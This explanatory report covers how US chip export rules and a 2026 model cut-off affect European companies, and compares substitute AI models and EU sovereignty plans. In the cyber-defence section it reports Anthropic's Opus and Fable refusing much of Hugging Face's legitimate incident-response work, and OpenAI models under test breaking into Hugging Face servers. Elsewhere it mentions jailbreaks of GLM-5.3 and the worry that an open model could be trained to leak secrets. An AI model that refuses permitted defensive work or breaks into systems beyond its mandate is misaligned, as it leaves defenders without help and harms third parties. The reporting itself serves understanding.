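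Europe's strongest position is in components. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that are essential for manufacturing advanced chips. But the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that 63 per cent of the customers of companies in the EU's chip value chain, and nearly 80 per cent of their suppliers, were outside the EU. Withholding components would hurt Europe's own exporters and expose them to retaliation from countries whose materials they need.

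American laboratories also employ European researchers, but Europe cannot easily use this as leverage because the researchers have already left and their governments cannot order them home. The French AI and Digital Council saw a chance to recruit some of them, but admitted that, apart from Mistral and AMI Labs, France had few employers where they could work on the most advanced models.

Computing power may become another source of leverage for Europe. Anthropic was so short of computing power that in May 2026 it agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month until 2029 to rent capacity. AI Frontiers argues that Europe should build data centres quickly and offer them to companies like Anthropic, which would then lose more if Washington restricted European access to their models. Europe mostly lacks this leverage so far, because high energy costs, slow planning and fragmented capital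 markets make it hard to build the data centres.

Revenue gives American companies a reason to lobby for their foreign customers, but the Commerce Department does not lose that revenue when it issues an order. AI Frontiers argues that a large market can influence export policy, citing Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China because the market mattered so much to the company. BIS still restricted the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, in April 2025. Anthropic's European customers lost access to both models even though its business there was growing fast in June.

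## How do American chip controls affect European suppliers and data centres?

American chip controls mostly limit whom a European company may do business with. Companies in most of Europe can buy advanced AI chips for their own use at home without an American licence. The controls affect companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, have a Chinese owner, run sites in certain countries in Asia and South America, or sell machines to Chinese chip factories.

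### What Washington is trying to stop

Before November 2026, BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to a company headquartered in China wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company could get around this if another firm bought the chips and secretly shipped them on, which American officials call diversion. It could also rent chips over the internet while they stayed abroad.

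Renting out remote access to chips was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote computing as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could serve customers in places where exporting the same chips would have required a licence. In the rule that took effect on 19 November, BIS argues that rented chips can train models that help a hostile state develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation.

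The best-known evidence of diversion concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information gives a figure of more than $7 billion for Nvidia's chip sales to China in the same affair. The figures may measure different things, and neither is an official finding, but even a small part of either sum would buy a large cluster. Suspicions about one company in Singapore are a reason to watch Singapore, but they are little evidence about Brazil, which BIS also placed among the countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

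American policy towards China has become less strict in one respect. Under a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers applications to send certain less powerful chips to China case by case. The same rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want chips in third countries. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting such a chip in China than in Europe. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), the administration had already relaxed its limits on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it feared that Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei. The same argument could apply to European operators that lose Chinese customers.

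BIS also described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen BIS issue a rule that it had not written. European companies can still send comments to BIS, but the officials who could best explain the rule may work elsewhere.

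### A cloud operator in Rotterdam

The rule covers data centres "wherever located" that serve companies from countries under an American arms embargo. A cloud company in Rotterdam that rents out its 4,000 H100s would therefore have to comply if it served such companies. Some press accounts wrongly described the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

The operator must first find out which of its customers the rule covers. The rule applies to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the American list of more than twenty arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Volvo Cars, a Swedish company, would appear to be covered because the Chinese group Geely controls it. The operator also has to check who uses the chips that resellers rent, because the rule covers indirect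 access. For example, if an Irish firm rents 1,000 chips in Rotterdam and lets a laboratory in Beijing use them, the rule applies to the laboratory's use.

The operator then has to work out how much computing power these customers get. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS used in the AI Diffusion Rule, which equals about 760 H100s or a smaller number of more powerful chips. Morrison Foerster note that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as one system. If the Dutch company balances its load between Rotterdam and Frankfurt, it may have to add the two together. It would also be safer to count all its Chinese customers together than to give each a separate allowance. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the counting method to be among the main subjects of industry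 comments.

Above the threshold, somebody needs a licence, and who that is depends on when the Chinese customer arrives:

- If Nvidia or a server dealer knows before delivery that the chips will serve such a customer, the seller has to apply. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by failing to ask.
- If the operator already has the chips and later signs up the Chinese customer, the operator itself has to apply. The rule treats the new use as a transfer, even though no chip has moved.
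- If the operator was already serving the customer when the rule appeared, it has 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

The last case threatens future supplies. A data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will lose customers over a few years, whether or not it keeps the Chinese contract. BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, but a small operator may decide that one customer isn't worth the legal fees.

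This rule does not turn every sale of computing power into an export. Wiley conclude that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on remote computing but left part of it intact. The licence requirement attaches to the chips, which are physical goods and clearly subject to the EAR, so the rule avoids the weakness in the June directive, where the government had to argue that using a model was itself an export. The usual allowance for products with only a small share of American content does not apply, so a French manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building controlled chips into a server that is otherwise European.

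Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. A Chinese shopping company could rent 2,000 H100s in Rotterdam to suggest shoes to its European customers, but it would need permission to train a language model on them. The data centre operator may have to rely on the customer's word about how it uses the chips, since cloud companies usually can't see what their customers are running.

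A Dutch company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers isn't providing computing to a Chinese company. It would be if the model's Chinese developer rented those servers to sell the model's answers to European users, and the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" such a company.

Nvidia warned its customers of possible American legal action over Chinese access to its chips, Arab Times' *Nvidia Warns Customers Over China Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported the day after BIS released the rule. European operators will probably face more questions about their customers whenever they place an order. They may also have to review old contracts, because Morrison Foerster found that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the advisory opinions of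 2009 and 2014 would have a strong defence, but might still find a legal dispute burdensome.

### A factory in Brazil or Singapore

The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil differently from Europe. Anyone sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now needs a licence, whether or not a Chinese company is involved. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

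Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if someone files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. BIS made no similar exception for companies from allied countries. If a German and an American carmaker each order 64 chips for factories in Brazil, only the German order needs a licence. BIS mentions no minimum quantity in its description of the requirement.

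The German company might avoid the problem by sending its pictures to a data centre in Frankfurt, if the factory can tolerate the delay. It could also rent computing power in São Paulo from Amazon, which can import its own chips under the American exemption. That would be the easiest solution for many companies, but it would make them more dependent on American clouds. European cloud companies are at a disadvantage. OVHcloud, a French company with data centres in Singapore, competes there with American companies that don't need a licence for each new delivery of chips.

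The table shows how the rule applies to companies with a site in Spain or Brazil. The first row applies only if the buyer has no Chinese owner.

| Situation | American licence? |
|---|---|
| A Spanish company buys chips for its own use in Madrid | No |
| A Chinese-owned company buys chips for its own use in Madrid | Yes, and BIS will presume refusal |
| A data centre in Madrid rents 500 H100s to its only Chinese customer | No |
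| It rents the same customer 1,000 H100s to train a model | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| It rents the customer 1,000 H100s for product recommendations | No |
| A Spanish company buys chips for its factory in São Paulo | Yes |
| An American company buys chips for its factory in São Paulo | No, with reports |

### A chip designer in Grenoble

Most European companies that design advanced chips have them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. Another company may then package the chip, which means mounting it in a protective case with electrical connections. BIS worries that a Chinese designer will order an AI chip through a company that seems harmless. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order appeared to match that chip, though Sophgo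 denied doing business with Huawei.

In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, even if the customer ordered it for a camera or a car. A later notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer can apply to BIS and be "approved" by a committee of officials, the designer can be "authorised" by meeting criteria set out in the regulations, or an approved packaging company can handle the chip. BIS planned to change these arrangements on 13 April 2026 but postponed the change four days beforehand.

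The November rule removes some of these options for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A designer in Grenoble should therefore keep the same options if its parent is French, but would have fewer if a Chinese group owned it. A company based in Munich whose design team works in Singapore may also be affected, and should check before placing its next order.

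If the Grenoble company can't overcome the presumption, its chip counts as a controlled AI chip, but the chip can still go from Taiwan to France without a licence. The company may need a licence to have the chip packaged in Malaysia or to sell it to a distributor in Singapore. BIS kept an exception for the manufacture of advanced chips, which may cover the packaging but would not normally cover the sale. For a young company, the biggest problem may be delay, because a foundry with more orders than it can fill has little reason to wait while a small customer proves that its camera chip isn't a controlled AI chip.

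### ASML and the Chinese market

European suppliers of chipmaking equipment are in a stronger position because Washington needs their help. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The best AI chips can't be made without its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer several times, but this is slower and wastes more silicon.

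The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the better DUV machines as well. A month later BIS claimed authority over exports of two older DUV models to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained hardly any American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for those two models so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington, though this meant adopting much of the American policy.

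In December 2024, BIS again extended its controls on foreign-made equipment through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to apply their own controls. Earlier, in October 2022, BIS had restricted what Americans could do for advanced Chinese chip factories, so ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

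ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. It expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The company expects about 20 per cent of that to come from China, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. That would be about €9 billion.

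In 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales, or about €10 billion. Its share has since fallen by almost half, but its spending has fallen by only about a tenth. The share fell mostly because customers elsewhere have roughly doubled their purchases during the AI boom. Chinese chipmakers were also stocking up in 2024, which made that year's sales to China unusually high. These figures don't support the idea that controls have ruined ASML's Chinese business, though they can't show how many EUV machines China would have bought if it had been allowed to.

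The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress had not passed by mid-October, would further restrict sales of DUV machines to China. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued that it would speed up China's development of competing machines. Dassen has an interest in opposing the bill, which could cost ASML billions, and *Global Times*, the Chinese state-run newspaper that printed his argument, had an interest in publicising it. The argument is still a serious one, because Chinese factories that can buy Dutch machines have less reason to accept worse ones from a local supplier. The American reply is that China will try to replace ASML whatever happens, so it's better to slow it down in the meantime.

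If the act stopped all of ASML's business in China, which is more than the company says the act would do, ASML would lose at most about €9 billion a year at current rates. It could make up part of this loss by selling to other customers, some of whom are already discussing machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by as much again in 2028, and demand has put it under pressure to do more. But a factory that assembles EUV machines can't simply switch to DUV machines, or vice versa.

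The same applies to ASML's suppliers. Zeiss in Germany makes the optics for both EUV and DUV machines, so it could shift some work if China stopped buying. Trumpf makes lasers for EUV machines and depends much less on China's DUV orders. A small Dutch workshop that makes one metal frame for an older DUV model would be at greater risk, even if ASML was doing well.

ASML is also vulnerable to controls on servicing. Lithography machines need parts, repairs and upgrades for many years, and service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than a quarter of ASML's sales. A control on servicing would affect machines that ASML sold to China long ago, and would give its customers elsewhere reason to wonder whether the same could happen to them.

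### Forty billion dollars of American chips

In a joint statement on trade with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

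The $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million chips at $30,000 each, a rough price for an H100 when that model was new. The statement set a 2028 deadline for the EU's energy purchases but none for the chips, and it didn't commit any specific buyer to place an order. The EU doesn't buy chips on that scale itself, and many of the chips in European data centres belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neither side appears to have published a running total of purchases. European demand for AI may well produce $40 billion of orders in time, but it would probably have done so without the statement.

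The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule made it easier for countries such as Poland to get American chips. But BIS had announced the repeal three months before the joint statement, so it can hardly have been a reward for Europe's promises.

The promise on security has been harder to carry out, perhaps because the two sides meant different things by it. A European government could protect a data centre against theft and check its customers without restricting what ASML sells to China. France objected to the EU joining Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, until it received informal assurances that membership would not oblige the EU to copy American chip export controls. Reiners reports that the EU did not get even an informal assurance about its future access to advanced American chips.

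The November rule has since given Washington part of what it wanted from the security promise, because American law now requires European data centres to find out whether their customers have Chinese owners. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new chip licences or a lower status in the American export system, so a government that did little to check its data centres could make chips harder to buy for every company in the country.

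## What could European companies use instead?

A European company that loses an American model can move to another closed American model, an open-weight model from the United States or China, or a European model. In June the easiest choice was another closed American model, because the directive covered only two models from one developer. Switching to another American developer would not help if the US government restricted several of them at once. A company can guard against this by keeping an open-weight model on machines it controls. The best open-weight model now scores higher than Claude Fable 5, which European companies could not use in June.

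### Scores and prices

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, covers coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In the version published on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 46. Anthropic extended its lead in November, when its Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

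Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and charge more for what the model writes than for what the customer sends. The Kimi price in the table comes from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), which notes that GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same. The price and score for Mistral Large 4, the leading European model, come from *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). The Progress Index is a second scale from the same testing firm, designed to compare models over time.

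| Model | Type | Intelligence Index | Progress Index, 3 December | Dollars per million tokens, sent / written | Who could cut off the developer's own service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | American, closed | 65 (November) | 368 | 8 / 40 | Anthropic or Washington |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | American, closed | 55 (27 October) | – | 2 / 10 | OpenAI or Washington |
| Amazon Ergo | American, open-weight | – | 323 | Depends on the host | Amazon or Washington |
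| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | 46 (27 October) | 337 | 2 / 10 | Moonshot or Beijing |
| Mistral Large 4 | French, open-weight | 26 (9 November) | – | 0.70 / 2.10 | Mistral or Paris |

For the three open-weight models, nobody in the last column can remotely withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded.

Reiners expects European companies to find Chinese models hard to resist because they perform like American ones and are much cheaper to run. This is true of some Chinese models. Willison reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, released in the summer, costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. But Kimi K3.1 Pro costs as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores nine points lower, so a company would need a reason other than price or performance to buy it from Moonshot.

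Token prices also don't reflect how much text a model writes to finish a job. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, whereas DeepSeek's model cost about three cents on an earlier version of the index. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed between versions, but a nearly thousandfold difference is too large for that change to explain.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

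In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on the Progress Index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

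This number depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink suddenly when somebody publishes a better open model. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

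According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the first to reach Kimi's. So within six months of the June directive, European companies could download one model roughly level with Fable 5 and another that was better.

Other tests show a larger gap. Kimi was three points behind the leader on the previous version of the Intelligence Index and twelve points behind on the new one. Artificial Analysis had changed several tests at once, and 60 per cent of the new index uses questions or answers that are not public. The use of private material may explain the larger gap, because a developer can train a model on public tests, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten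 months behind on private ones.

Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drawing charts and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks. The trial was small, and each model had only one attempt, but it resembles a company's work more than a published exam does. The gap is therefore probably at least three months, and a company should test a substitute on its own documents before relying on it.

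### Another American model

Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google takes the least work and loses the least quality, but the new model may still be worse at the work a particular company needs. In a November benchmark covering eleven fields, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

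This substitute protects against an order that names one developer, but the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, and could do so on the same day.

A company gets more protection from downloading an American open-weight model, such as Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December. A company that runs Ergo in Amazon's cloud gets much less, because it would lose the model if it lost its cloud account. The US government could also stop an American developer from publishing its next model, although officials have said that their review of new models would exclude open-weight ones.

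### Chinese weights on European machines

Siemens and some other large European companies already use Chinese models, but nobody seems to have counted how many smaller firms do the same. The best-documented cases are North American. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Coinbase and Shopify use Chinese models to cut costs, and that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek.

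Privacy depends mostly on where the model runs. A company that uses Moonshot's API sends its customers' data to a Chinese supplier, but Moonshot receives nothing if the company runs the same weights on its own machines. Running the weights outside Moonshot's servers also avoids any shortage of computing capacity there. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran out of capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July.

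A developer could still train a model to act against its users' interests. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, warned that someone could alter a model so that it passed a company's secrets to outsiders (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral sells competing models, and Stock gave no example of a Chinese model doing this. A company can reduce the risk by blocking the model's internet access, which is simple for a program that sorts insurance claims but much harder for an agent that has to browse the web and send email.

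A second security objection is weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI had a similar result with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks its testers set.

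GLM-5.3's weak safeguards are mainly a danger to people other than the companies using it, because they make the model useful to criminals whether or not a Danish insurer adopts it. They are a risk to the insurer only if it lets the public use the model, because a customer might get it to write something harmful.

Public buyers and operators of critical infrastructure may also face political objections to Chinese models. Reiners notes that the EU now treats China as a "systemic rival" and has passed or proposed several laws to protect European markets. A supplier that builds a Chinese model into hospital software may therefore have to remove it later.

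### China's own export controls

Beijing could also limit what its companies send abroad. On 16 October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

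The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. A European company could therefore keep using the Kimi or DeepSeek weights it already has. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports that need permission. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

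The Chinese draft rules would most affect companies that want to run their own copy of a model. A company in Leipzig could still send questions to a restricted model in China, but the developer might need a licence to install that model in Frankfurt. The American directive in June affected different customers, because it stopped people from using a model that stayed on American servers.

So far the draft has not stopped the most important release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the ministry's announcement, on the date it had promised. The risk is greater for future models, because the ministry could refuse even a "simplified" license for a model it considers too useful to foreign armies.

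### Mistral and the other Europeans

Mistral, based in Paris, released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and the weights on 29 October. It trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

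Large 4 has closed part of that gap, mostly in programming. It scored 48 per cent on a test of coding agents, a result Mistral calls effectively tied with GLM-5.3, and it used 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. Nolan reports that it reached 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, against 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. People comparing code without knowing which model had written it preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

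Mistral Large 4's general score of 26 is far below Kimi's 46. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding", but it scores 51 per cent on a cybersecurity index in Mistral's own chart, behind two other open models at 56 and 57 per cent. Mistral's claim to be the best in the West is easier to accept for coding than in general, because Ergo appeared a month later.

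Mistral's licence allows anyone to download Large 4 and use it commercially, but a company that offers the model as a service, such as a cloud provider, needs a separate agreement with Mistral, Maier explains. A manufacturer running it for its own engineers doesn't need one. A software company whose product passes customers' questions to the model should ask a lawyer.

There are few other European candidates. Mistral's smaller model, Mistral Small 4, has a more permissive licence and is easier to run, but it scores only 4 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4*. Germany's Aleph Alpha has merged with Cohere of Canada. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Cohere's Command A+ among the models with the shortest delay before answering, at 0.41 seconds, and HyperNova 60B, from Spain's Multiverse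 Computing, as the second fastest at generating text. Speed is useful for a telephone assistant, but the four most capable models in the comparison were all from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Europe thus has one developer whose large model can compete with good open models from China, and only for some work. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told journalists in June that Europe needs several providers, because nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights. His warning applies to Mistral as much as to Moonshot, since Mistral could keep its next model closed. The EU can decide in its funding plans whether developers that receive public money should have to publish their weights.

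### What a downloaded copy protects against

A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or is ordered to stop exporting it. The company also decides when to update, so the supplier can't withdraw a version the company has tested.

But the copy does not improve by itself. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last open model a European company could get, it would be about 15 months behind closed models by December 2027, assuming they kept advancing at the same pace. The company could train it further on its own data, but that would not turn it into a new frontier model.

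Large models also need a lot of hardware. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least three. If the larger models were stored as compactly, Mistral Large 4, with about 1.05 trillion parameters, would need eight, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), would need 21. At $30,000 each, those 21 chips would cost $630,000, not including any extra memory for users' requests.

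A small company would therefore rent the machines, and an outage at the provider would stop the model too. If the United States restricted chip exports to Europe, the company could not easily add more machines when demand grew. Europe already has few chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, which leaves 18 per cent for all other countries.

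### When a few months matter

Much office work requires only a fixed level of accuracy. Once a model reads the amounts on invoices correctly often enough, a better one adds little. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of such repetitive work. For a company that uses AI for these tasks, a model from September is still a good substitute in December.

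The standard a model must meet for cyber defence rises whenever attackers get a better model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed how little time defenders can have. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

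Open models are also further behind in cybersecurity. The best of them in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 162 in April, and the best closed models now score 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on these dates, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

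A bank limited to open models has the same tools as an ordinary criminal, who can also download them. The bank is at a disadvantage against an attacker with a closed model, such as a foreign intelligence service using a stolen account. It also loses the head start that Anthropic's first partners had.

The safeguards on closed models can also block defenders. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to a Chinese model from Z.ai. A security team may therefore want an open model alongside a closed one, even if it never expects an export order.

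### When does a second model pay for itself?

The Danish company from the earlier example, which sells claims software to insurers, loses €10,000 for every working day its software can't reach a model. All figures here are invented. Without preparation, the company needs 11 days to choose, connect and test a replacement, and loses €110,000. If it already has a tested second model, it loses one day, or €10,000. Preparation saves €100,000 per outage and costs €20,000 a year, mostly for repeated testing.

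The second model pays for itself if the yearly probability of an outage, *p*, multiplied by the saving, is greater than the yearly cost:

*p* × €100,000 > €20,000, so *p* > 20 per cent

The company would need to expect at least one such outage every five years, whether caused by a government order, a technical failure or a supplier's decision to retire a model.

The calculation is different for an order like the one in June, because Anthropic's older models kept working. If the company could have switched back to one within two days, it would have lost €20,000 without a second supplier and €10,000 with one. That €10,000 saving is less than the cost of preparation, so a second supplier would not have paid for itself even if Washington had issued such an order every year.

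The break-even probability also depends on which second model the company chooses. If half of the outages affecting its first American model also stopped its American substitute, because one order covered both or because both ran in the same cloud, the substitute would save an average of €50,000 per outage and the break-even probability would rise to 40 per cent. An open-weight model on rented European machines might cost €30,000 a year but work in every outage, which would give a break-even probability of 30 per cent. The American substitute would have the lower break-even probability only if it kept working in more than two-thirds of the outages.

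The company could also test the second model only on its most important task. If this cost €5,000 a year and avoided half of the €100,000 loss, the break-even probability would fall to 10 per cent.

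## What is the European Union doing to reduce the dependence?

The European Union's main plan is the Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals on cloud services, data centres, chips and open-source software. The European Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the June directive. By early December the cloud law at its centre was still going through the European Parliament and the Council. European companies would still have lost Claude Fable 5 on 12 June even if the whole package had been in force, because it deals mainly with the machines and services that models run on.

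In the Commission's first reaction to the directive, reported by Euronews on 14 June, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The directive had treated a Dutch bank and a Chinese laboratory alike, so he was presumably asking Washington to distinguish between them. According to The Decoder, he also said the episode further illustrated why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

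European researchers disagreed about how to reduce the dependence. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a rival to Fable 5 and should secure access by contract instead. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy took sovereignty to mean being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. The package is closest to Holz's view. It would reserve the most sensitive public work for suppliers whose services a foreign government can't easily cut off, and leave most of the market open.

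### Who pays

The European Commission's tech sovereignty package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, along with an Open Source Strategy and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy system (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

*European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), by Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open technology, lists an extra €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion over seven years for open source. Open Future notes that these are mostly "mobilisation targets", amounts the Commission hopes public and private investors will together spend. Most of the money is not in any EU budget.

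Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said when presenting the package that "taxpayers cannot foot this bill alone" and that Europe urgently needed private capital (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). The Commission has begun consulting governments, the European Investment Bank and other financiers about a large European equity fund.

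To meet the data-centre target in full, investors would have to spend about €20 billion a year for a decade across the EU's 27 countries. That is only somewhat more than the $15 billion a year that Anthropic, a single American laboratory, pays xAI for computing power.

### Four levels of public cloud

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would mainly bind public bodies, from town councils to EU agencies, and the cloud companies that sell to them. Within a year of the act entering into force, each national government would have to identify which public activities help preserve public order. It would consider how sensitive the data are, whether a foreign state could obtain them and what harm an interruption would do, and then choose a level of protection for each activity.

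| Level | How a cloud provider qualifies | Which public activities need it | Could an American-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assesses itself | Those that do not affect public order | Yes |
| 2 | Passes an independent audit, reviewed yearly | Less critical public-order work | Yes, under some arrangements |
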